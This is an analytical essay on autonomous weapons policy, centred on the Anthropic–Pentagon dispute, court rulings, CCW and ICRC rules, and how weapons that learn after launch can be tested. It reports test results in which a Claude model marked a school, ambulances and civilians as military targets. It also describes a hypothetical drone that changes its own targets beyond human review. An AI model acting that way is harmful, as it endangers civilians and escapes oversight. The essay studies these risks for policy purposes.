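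Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons, thinks Anthropic's position is reasonable but objects to its vocabulary. He complained in an interview, Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that nobody knows what "fully autonomous weapons" means. Amodei did define the term, as weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. His definition is narrower than the American definition of an autonomous weapon, which includes weapons with a supervising operator. It would cover a Harpy, which needs no frontier model, but not a ship's gun with a crew ready to override it.

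Horowitz also said that, as far as he knew, the Pentagon wasn't trying to put language models into autonomous weapons. If he is right, the two sides were arguing about who may set limits on a future use, and the outcome didn't affect any particular weapon.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth carried out the threat on 3 March. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that he barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two laws, a 2018 law on supply chain security in government purchasing and another on military procurement. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results.

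In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on the military procurement law. She found that the government wanted to make a public example of the company for its criticism and had no articulable basis to believe Anthropic would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the 2018 law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that whether the law applies depends on "what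 Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The department feared that people would die if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. Its evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. Refusing to answer researchers is weak evidence that a model would refuse during an operation, but the court only had to find the fear reasonable. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she didn't think the law was meant for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

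Neither ruling settled whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. The department feared that the model would refuse a valid order, while Anthropic feared that it would carry out an order and hit the wrong target. A model can fail in both ways, and training it to refuse less may make the second failure more common.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely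 because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

In the meantime, the department can keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, though the ruling doesn't cover the rest of the government. Anthropic claims the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

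The day after the listing, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader ban than Amodei's two exceptions. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* partly supports him, reporting that rules Anthropic announced on 8 October forbid using Claude to build targeting or fire-control software, or to weaponise drones. But Anthropic announced those rules seven months after the designation, and a military contract might have different terms.

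### How well the reasons for distrust hold up

Amodei's statement gives little of the argument for its conclusion. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, including the Harvard researchers Ryan Badman and Kanaka Rajan, give more of it in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). *Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also gives more of the argument. ARI relies on the earlier paper in places, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

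Both argue that a trained model can fail badly in conditions unlike its training data. ARI's best example is Maven, the Pentagon's software for finding objects in drone and satellite images, whose vision models had been trained on images of Afghanistan. When the United States tried to use it to track refugee movements in Ukraine, it wasn't useful until developers added images of Ukraine. This is good evidence that models fail in new places, but it doesn't fit well with ARI's claim that such failures come without warning. People noticed this failure because they were looking at the output and it hadn't led to a strike, whereas nobody can check the output of a drone that flies without a communications link.

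Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the risks are already visible in deployed weapons, but their evidence does not fully support this claim. One of their examples is a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The sources they cite for it are a study of how drivers understand a self-driving system faced with a tampered stop sign, and an essay on AI errors. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of failure many times, but there are still few documented cases from battlefields.

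Their argument about testing is stronger. If developers train a model on many landscapes but tune and test it only in temperate Europe, each round of tuning fits it more closely to Europe, and it may get worse in the tropics without any test revealing this. Testing it in all conditions would take a lot of data. In the earlier example, a tester needed about 2,800 labelled non-targets to approve a recogniser for one set of conditions. Six landscapes, four kinds of weather and three levels of light make 72 combinations, which would take about 200,000 labelled examples. Testers could reduce this number by assuming that snow affects forests and fields in the same way, but these models are known for reacting to differences that people would expect to be irrelevant.

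Horowitz agrees that nobody knows quite how to test a language model for this use, but he finds that reassuring because he doubts such a weapon would pass the Pentagon's review. He also argues that nobody wants weapons to work more than militaries do, since soldiers' lives depend on them. That incentive is weaker when the people at risk are civilians near the target, whom a commander may never hear about. It also didn't get Patriot's identification problems fixed before the Iraq war, even though those problems put allied pilots at risk.

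Opacity is a weaker reason by itself. ARI contrasts trained models with rule-based systems such as Patriot. An opaque model makes an accident harder to explain, but testers can count its mistakes without knowing how it makes them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues themselves would put performance in real conditions ahead of interpretability. Opacity matters most in conditions where a model hasn't been tested, because engineers who don't know how it recognises tanks can't predict how well it would do in a new landscape without testing it there.

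Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that critics worry a contractor's vague assurances about its design can obscure who is accountable. Horowitz answers that American policy and international law hold a person responsible for every use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous drone. Both can be right. The law can hold the commander who launched the weapon responsible, but blaming him achieves little if he could not have known how it would behave.

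Schneider, the interviewer, asked what good such rules would do if the department's leaders ignored the law. Horowitz replied that this would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, rather than an argument about autonomous weapons. That is a fair answer about weapons, but it doesn't help a supplier asked to accept "any lawful use" terms, who has to rely entirely on the customer's respect for the law.

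The last worry is that two automatic systems could start firing at each other by mistake. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an armed system on a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back. If the other side has a similar system, the exchange could be well under way before anyone understood how it began. They describe no actual case, but even a low error rate could matter. If patrols met 100 times a day and one side's software misread one meeting in 10,000, it would fire by mistake about every 100 days. If the other side returned fire automatically, any of these mistakes could start a battle. Requiring a person to approve each shot might prevent most of them.

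Horowitz isn't very worried about a rogue drone swarm, because militaries are cautious and some accountable person has to activate the swarm. But the two systems on the border could each work as their designers intended and still start a fight. Systems with fixed rules can do this too, so the main problem is speed. Learning would make the problem worse, because neither side could test its system against the other's software after it had changed.

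### The case for autonomous weapons

Horowitz stresses that autonomous weapons predate modern AI. About 40 militaries have had autonomous weapons such as the Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun, since the early 1980s. A radar-homing missile steers itself to a radar after launch, and nobody can call it back, even if the radar is on the roof of a school. Horowitz considers these weapons far better than the area bombing of the Second World War.

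This history is a good argument against treating all autonomy as new and intolerable. It is weaker support for newer designs, because most of the older weapons, like the Harpy, look for targets that few other objects resemble. Decades of experience with Phalanx provide little information about how often a drone searching a town for army trucks would target a civilian van instead.

The argument from precision has a similar gap, since a precise weapon hits the point a person or machine has chosen, even if that choice was wrong. On 28 February 2026, a US strike reportedly hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. IBTimes UK cites Bloomberg's finding that flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI contributed. More precise guidance would not have corrected these problems.

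Schneider compared autonomous weapons to self-driving taxis, which might be safer than a tired human driver. Horowitz agreed that if a weapon hits its target more reliably than an exhausted 18-year-old, and a person remains accountable, the ethical arguments against it aren't very persuasive. The comparison is right in principle but hard to carry out, because an army that sends out one-way drones often can't count the wrong objects they hit the way a taxi company can count its crashes.

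Autonomy can also keep soldiers out of danger, as ARI accepts. The side that launches the weapon gets that benefit, while the people near the target bear the risk of its mistakes. Protecting soldiers is still a serious argument for autonomy in a country that has too few of them, and a commander who ignored it would risk his troops' lives.

ARI considers jamming the strongest argument for autonomy, but also the clearest example of its danger, because nobody can stop a mistaken attack without a communications link. ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defensive systems. A drone with no link can't receive that decision, so the rule would either ground such drones or depend on waivers where supervision is hardest.

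The five-second figure is also weakly supported. ARI bases it partly on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars grasp a traffic situation. Elsewhere it argues that an operator with ten seconds or less can't properly check and override a recommendation, which would make five seconds too short. ARI does call the rule a minimum that can't guarantee real oversight. Its other proposal, a document stating where a system works and where nobody should use it, looks more useful, though updating the model could make the document inaccurate.

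### What a language model could do in targeting

A recogniser on a drone is a small model that performs a single task, many times a second, on the drone's own computer. A language model is far larger, usually runs in a data centre, and accepts instructions in ordinary words. Horowitz thinks the difference in location matters because an autonomous weapon, in the American sense, generally has no data link, so a model that works only through the cloud can't guide it.

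That keeps the model out of the weapon, but the model could still help with targeting. It could rank possible targets during planning, turn a commander's order into tasks for particular drones, or identify targets in images before launch. For example, a model in a data centre might propose a building as a target, and a missile with no AI aboard could destroy it later that day.

ARI cites reports that the military used Claude in this way during the war with Iran, inside the Maven Smart System, where software suggests targets and people decide. Amodei's exclusion doesn't cover this, because a person remains in the loop. Horowitz worries more about this use than about drones, since senior leaders may trust such tools too much and may not get the training soldiers do. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would ban AI systems from giving orders to soldiers. The contract dispute was therefore about a use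 that, by Horowitz's account, the Pentagon wasn't planning. Neither side objected to the use in Maven, which was already influencing which buildings to attack.

Language models also complicate the question of adaptation. Developers normally have to retrain a small recogniser to make it look for something new, but a language model takes its target profile from its instructions, so anyone who can edit them can change what it looks for within seconds. The editor might be another program, such as one that adds the latest field reports to the instructions. This change to the target profile would be the fourth kind of adaptation, even though the model stayed frozen. Investigators could not detect it by comparing the model's parameters before and after.

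Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI models, tested how well several of these models identify targets, using simulated drone images and real satellite photographs of Minab. In the photographs, a wall separates the school from a military compound. When asked for military targets, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of trials. NDTV reports that OpenAI's three models never marked it, but this shows that they can tell the school from the compound only if they did mark the compound. In the simulated scenes, Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and, in one image, 14 civilians. Several models marked soldiers who were surrendering.

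The test of Claude, Anthropic's own model, supports Amodei's claim about reliability better than anything in his statement. Anthropic called the results unacceptable. The test doesn't show that Claude had any part in the strike on the school, and a military user would probably give a model more than photographs.

### Trusted and trustworthy

Trust is an attitude people have toward a weapon, and a weapon is trustworthy if it deserves that trust in the conditions where they use it. People can trust a weapon that isn't trustworthy, as Patriot crews did when they relied on its software in the airspace over Iraq and Kuwait. A commander might also refuse to use a weapon that would make fewer mistakes than his gunners.

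Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that soldiers who work with opaque AI should see themselves as its handlers, like the handlers of combat dogs. A dog handler can't see into the dog's mind, but he has trained with it, can often sense when it is likely to go wrong, and is responsible for what happens when he releases it. AI handlers would likewise help train the system and try to trick it, decide in the field whether to use it, and afterwards help work out what went wrong.

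Wood also distinguishes trust in a system's performance (that it is capable and reliable) from moral trust (that it is ethical and sincere). A drone that strikes less reliably may be more ethical if it holds back when civilians are close. The refusals that the department held against Claude could likewise be a reason for moral trust in Claude, provided it refused the right requests. IBTimes UK reported that refusals of any kind were rare in the Vals tests.

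The proposal is sensible about responsibility and training, but familiarity is more likely to produce trust than to make that trust accurate. Wood concedes that even people who know their pets well can fail to predict what they will do. Attachment can also distort judgment, as in his example of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot. With a one-way drone, a handler would rarely see the mistakes he needs to learn from.

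One advantage of drones over dogs is that a thousand of them can carry the same frozen model, so what a handler learns from ten applies to the rest, though so does any fault he misses. An update can make that experience useless. Vals found that Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked at least one target in 6 per cent of its responses to satellite images. Opus 5.5, released ten months later, did so in 92 per cent. A handler who had learned from the older model that Claude rarely marks targets would have been badly wrong about the newer one. He could at least have seen from the version number that the model had changed, whereas a weapon that retrained itself in the field might change without any visible sign.

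## Rules for weapons that learn after activation

No treaty specifically forbids a weapon from changing how it recognises targets after launch. The general law of war applies to it as to any other weapon, and governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) have proposed more specific rules. The imagined drone that teaches itself to recognise white-painted tanks over a snowy front is a good test of these rules because its learning is useful but happens where nobody can check it.

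### What learning does to a legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military target and limit its effects. If the weapon uses a trained model to recognise targets, reviewers have to rely heavily on test results, because they can't tell from the design what the model will classify as a target.

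Suppose reviewers approve the snow drone because it rarely mistook farm machinery for tanks in tests. Then, over the snow, its recogniser begins to mistake tractors for tanks. The airframe and warhead haven't changed, but the finding that justified the approval is no longer true. Article 36 applies to "new" weapons and doesn't specify how much change makes an old weapon new. Fitting a different warhead raises the same question, but engineers can send those plans to the lawyers first, whereas a weapon that learns in flight changes without review.

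States also apply the duty unevenly. According to an automated transcript of a debate in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine's delegate said that some states outside the Protocol have effective reviews while some parties to it have none. China is a party, but Gerald Mako writes in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China, much like other major powers, reveals very little about its reviews. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell whether a government would give a retrained weapon another legal review.

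### China's "evolution" criterion

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) makes learning part of the definition of an unacceptable weapon. It lists five basic characteristics:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
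4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns by interacting with its environment and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

The paper suggests that states could ban weapons with all five characteristics, following the example of the existing protocol on blinding lasers. Such a ban would not cover the snow drone. The drone is lethal and autonomous, it learns, and it may be impossible to stop, but it doesn't kill regardless of target, because it attacks only what it identifies as tanks. It may not have the fifth characteristic either, because its makers might have expected it to learn about snow.

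The ban would also add little to existing law. Indiscriminate weapons are already prohibited, so every weapon with the fourth characteristic is unlawful anyway. The proposal would ban only those that also learn and can't be stopped, and a manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding a way to switch the weapon off.

China had some reason to combine characteristics, since lethality alone would cover nearly every weapon. A stricter version could drop the fourth characteristic and ban lethal autonomous weapons that nobody can stop and that expand what they attack. It would cover the snow drone if adding tractors to its targets counted as an unexpected expansion. China itself encouraged more specific criteria for judging autonomy and evolution.

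The paper's description of acceptable weapons is much more demanding. They must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. A drone without a radio link can't meet these conditions, but if it distinguishes between targets, it doesn't have all five unacceptable characteristics either. Many of the drones that matter most for adaptive targeting therefore fit neither description.

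China's *Working paper* (2025) supports further talks and a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns, but doesn't mention evolution or the other four characteristics. The omission isn't evidence of a change of policy, because the paper covers conventional weapons generally and gives more space to mine clearance than to autonomous weapons. Mako found that China kept the five-part test throughout the 2025 talks.

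### The Red Cross and unpredictable weapons

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives learning after activation as one example of what can make weapons unpredictable. If machine learning lets weapons change how they function after activation and users can't predict the result, users lack control over the weapons' effects, which "potentially renders them indiscriminate by nature".

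The ICRC's reasoning starts from the commander's duties. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon doesn't know which object it will strike, and so must judge beforehand whether every strike it might make would be lawful, for as long as it is active and everywhere it can go. That judgment also has to allow for foreseeable changes, such as a bus arriving. This is already difficult when the recogniser is frozen. If the recogniser changes after activation, the set of objects that might trigger a strike is no longer the one the commander assessed.

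The proposed ban applies to unpredictable weapons, so it would not cover every weapon that learns. A drone that only recalculated the average brightness of its images might stay predictable enough, while one that retrained itself on its own guesses probably would not. This test is better than China's because a weapon can fail it without being unstoppable or already indiscriminate. Someone would still have to decide how much prediction is "sufficient", and the ICRC doesn't propose a figure.

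The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. The bus looks the same throughout, so a better recogniser could not tell when it is a lawful target. A tank remains a lawful target whatever it is being used for, so the restriction would reduce the need for learning in the field. Some need would remain because tanks can be repainted.

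### The American rule on retesting

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon system to be verified and tested again if the system changes after passing its initial operational tests, to make sure that critical safety features still work. This includes regression testing, which checks whether a change has damaged something that worked before. The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, reads the rule as covering changes that result from machine learning.

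On that reading, the snow drone would need new tests as soon as it had learned something, and it can't be tested in flight. Taken literally, the directive rules out any learning after activation that affects the weapon's behaviour, although it doesn't explicitly ban learning. A developer might reply that the learning procedure is the system, that testers approved it, and that its normal operation isn't a change. If officials accepted this, the directive would protect people much less, because the tests would cover only how the weapon learns, not what it has learned.

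The directive is also only policy, so the government can rewrite it. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story, reports that a presidential memorandum in early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The deadline passed in early September, but it isn't clear whether the Pentagon met it or what happened to the retesting rule. In July, Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued for updating the existing definitions.

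The US military had already approved new targeting doctrine in April. The doctrine envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It also says that fast wars and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current systems, so the response does not contradict the doctrine's account of future ones.

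### The clause on mission parameters

States in the CCW, the UN convention under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, have considered a rule specifically on self-learning. Under their expert group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", which explicitly includes changes through real-time machine learning.

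Mission parameters are different from a model's parameters. The draft didn't define them, but the preceding clause called for states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. A weapon that extended its own search area, or switched from tanks to bridges, would clearly be changing its mission. The snow drone is a harder case because its orders still specify tanks in a certain valley until dusk, but the objects that count as tanks have changed.

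A government could therefore argue that the drone had kept to its mission parameters. The better reading is that it had not, because a trained recogniser contains the target profile, and mentioning machine learning would serve little purpose if the clause covered only written orders. Explicitly including the recogniser in the clause would be safer.

The word "significantly" was another weakness. The *CCW Report* from Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, records that some participants were concerned about the word. A few also pointed out that AI systems change continuously, and that the draft only recommended legal reviews, testing and training. A separate clause recommended reviewing modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. This clause would cover the snow drone more clearly, but a state can't review a modification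 that the weapon makes between launch and impact.

### What the experts agreed in September

At the September session, the British delegate proposed asking whether a modification had a "material" impact, a standard she said was more familiar in legal reviews. On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, announced that the text now used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to another transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A familiar word may help lawyers reach similar answers, but it sets no threshold for engineers, such as how many tractors a recogniser may start to mistake for tanks before the change is material.

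The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. Earlier that day, Türkiye said it understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, according to the United Nations transcript. The clause on mission parameters was therefore still in the text on the last day of talks. Türkiye didn't mention learning, but its interpretation could permit the snow drone if the human had authorised "tanks".

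The chair also clarified that the text covers a weapon that decides which objects to attack within a category of targets a person has specified. A "specific group of targets", by contrast, is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. This distinction roughly separates a drone looking for any propane tank from a bomb released over a chosen column of vehicles, and it is more precise than the American term "group".

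Other parts of the text may matter more for learning than the clause on mission parameters. The ICRC's working paper describes a July draft that prohibited using weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. That draft also called for testing in realistic and varied conditions, and for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The British delegate explained that "traceable" usually refers to reconstructing an AI system's data and decisions, and suggested mentioning only explainability. Dropping traceability would be a loss for weapons that learn, because investigators might get a good explanation of how the current model works and still not know when it began to accept tractors as targets, or which images caused the change.

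Türkiye said that the text created no new legal obligations, and that even the word "must" only restated duties a state already had. At a later meeting, Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained there that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. One of those paragraphs asked states not to make or acquire weapons that they couldn't use lawfully.

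Since 2022, British policy has required context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can supervise the weapon in real time or control it by setting its operating limits beforehand, so nobody has to choose each target. Learning after activation would undermine control through preset limits, because the weapon could change what those limits mean.

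### The review conference

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November, after a night of negotiations. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

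Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed such negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, and about 100 states supported binding rules. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a proposal. Until the experts finish in 2028, and perhaps afterwards, the main limits on a weapon that learns will be the existing law of war and the rules each state sets for itself.

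### How many tests one version needs

Nearly all of these rules depend on someone showing that a weapon is predictable or that a change hasn't made it worse. Suppose a reviewer will approve a recogniser only if it wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 non-targets. In the earlier example, meeting a similar standard took about 2,800 error-free trials.

If the true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of no errors in n trials would be 0.999 multiplied by itself n times. For 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

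$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

About 3,000 trials without an error are therefore enough. If the recogniser makes one error, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total to reach the same conclusion. The trials must also resemble real use and be independent, so 3,000 video frames of the same ten tractors are closer to ten trials than to 3,000.

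A recogniser that only just meets the standard will almost always fail this test, because passing requires 3,000 trials without a mistake.

| True rate of false alarms | Chance of no errors in 3,000 trials |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |

Even a recogniser twice as good as required would fail the test nearly four times out of five, so developers would be tempted to adjust it and try again. If they tested 14 different versions, all with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be about an even chance that at least one passed. That version would have passed by luck, and a reviewer who didn't know about the other 13 would be misled.

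An update can invalidate this evidence because the 3,000 trials tested the old version. If a navy updated its recogniser every six days, as Project AMMO has shown is possible, it would need about 180,000 new trials a year to test every version to this standard. Reusing the same images would not solve the problem. If developers kept choosing whichever update did best on them, even the result for old conditions would become unreliable.

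### Freezing the model

The simplest remedy is to forbid any change to the model between approval and impact. This keeps the test results valid for the weapon and satisfies the American retesting rule. Inspectors could check compliance fairly easily by comparing the digital fingerprint of the weapon's model with the stored fingerprint of the approved model. But no international inspections of this kind exist, and Türkiye insisted in September that the experts' report should not require states to share source code or training data.

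A frozen model also needs limits on where and when it can be used. If testers approved the model only for snow-free ground, the weapon should not fly when snow is forecast, and it should stop attacking if snow falls anyway. The December draft's limits on duration and area would help, because conditions are less likely to change during a short flight over a small area. These limits mean the weapon will sometimes be unavailable when a commander needs it.

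If a weapon uses a language model that takes its target profile from written instructions, a rule would have to freeze those instructions as well as the model's parameters, along with any threshold that determines when the weapon attacks. The CCW's clause has an advantage because it concerns changes to the mission, however the weapon makes them.

### Limiting what the weapon may change

A less restrictive rule would let a weapon learn as long as it stayed close to the approved version. Engineers can measure closeness without labels by running both versions on the same objects and counting how often they disagree. If d is the share of objects on which they disagree, the new version's error rate can't exceed the old one's by more than d:

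$$e_{\text{new}} \le e_{\text{old}} + d$$

If the approved version is wrong less than once in 1,000 answers, and an updated version disagrees with it less than once in 1,000, the updated version is wrong less than twice in 1,000. Reviewers could use a limit on disagreement to define a material change. They would have to compare each update with the approved version rather than with the previous update. Otherwise, thirty updates that each changed just under one answer in 1,000 could together change nearly 3 per cent of answers without any of them crossing the limit.

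But a useful update has to change many answers. In the earlier example, snow raised the false-alarm rate from 2 to 5 per cent, and bringing it back to 2 per cent meant changing the answer for at least 297 of the 9,900 non-targets. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would allow only about ten changes. Raising the limit wouldn't make the formula useful, because the approved version's error rate was measured in tests without snow.

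The weapon could be allowed to learn only to hold back, as suggested earlier for one-way drones. This solves part of the problem, because learning can't add tractors to its targets. But a drone that can attack only once may still do worse than the approved version over a whole mission. If it wrongly learns to ignore a tank that the approved version would have hit, it flies on and may attack a tractor that both versions mistake for a tank. To prevent this, the drone would have to end its mission after rejecting an object that the approved version would have attacked.

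### Reviewing each update

The remaining remedy is to let people retrain the recogniser on the ground and review each new version before the next launch. This allows far more adaptation than tight limits on learning in flight. It also fits the CCW draft, because a human intervenes before the change takes effect. But the review is a weak check if a lawyer approves a new version in an afternoon, using the developer's summary of its accuracy.

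Reviewers could save time by matching the effort to the change. A correction to the battery display needs a quick regression test, while a recogniser that disagrees with its predecessor on 3 per cent of objects needs new labelled trials in the conditions where the army will use it. Reviewers could begin with the objects on which the two versions disagree. In a sample of 10,000, that would be about 300 objects, which people could check in a day or two. If the new version was wrong about 40 of them and the old one about 260, the new version would make 220 fewer errors on the sample.

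That comparison shows whether the update is an improvement, but not whether it is good enough. Both versions may mistake the same tractors for tanks, and a reviewer who checks only their disagreements won't find those errors. To show that the new version is wrong less than once in 1,000, testers still need about 3,000 error-free trials that include objects on which the versions agree. An army under attack may not have time for that. It would then have to choose between an old version it knows is doing badly and a new one that is probably better but less well tested. Commanders already make such choices with other equipment, and a person would at least make this one before launch.
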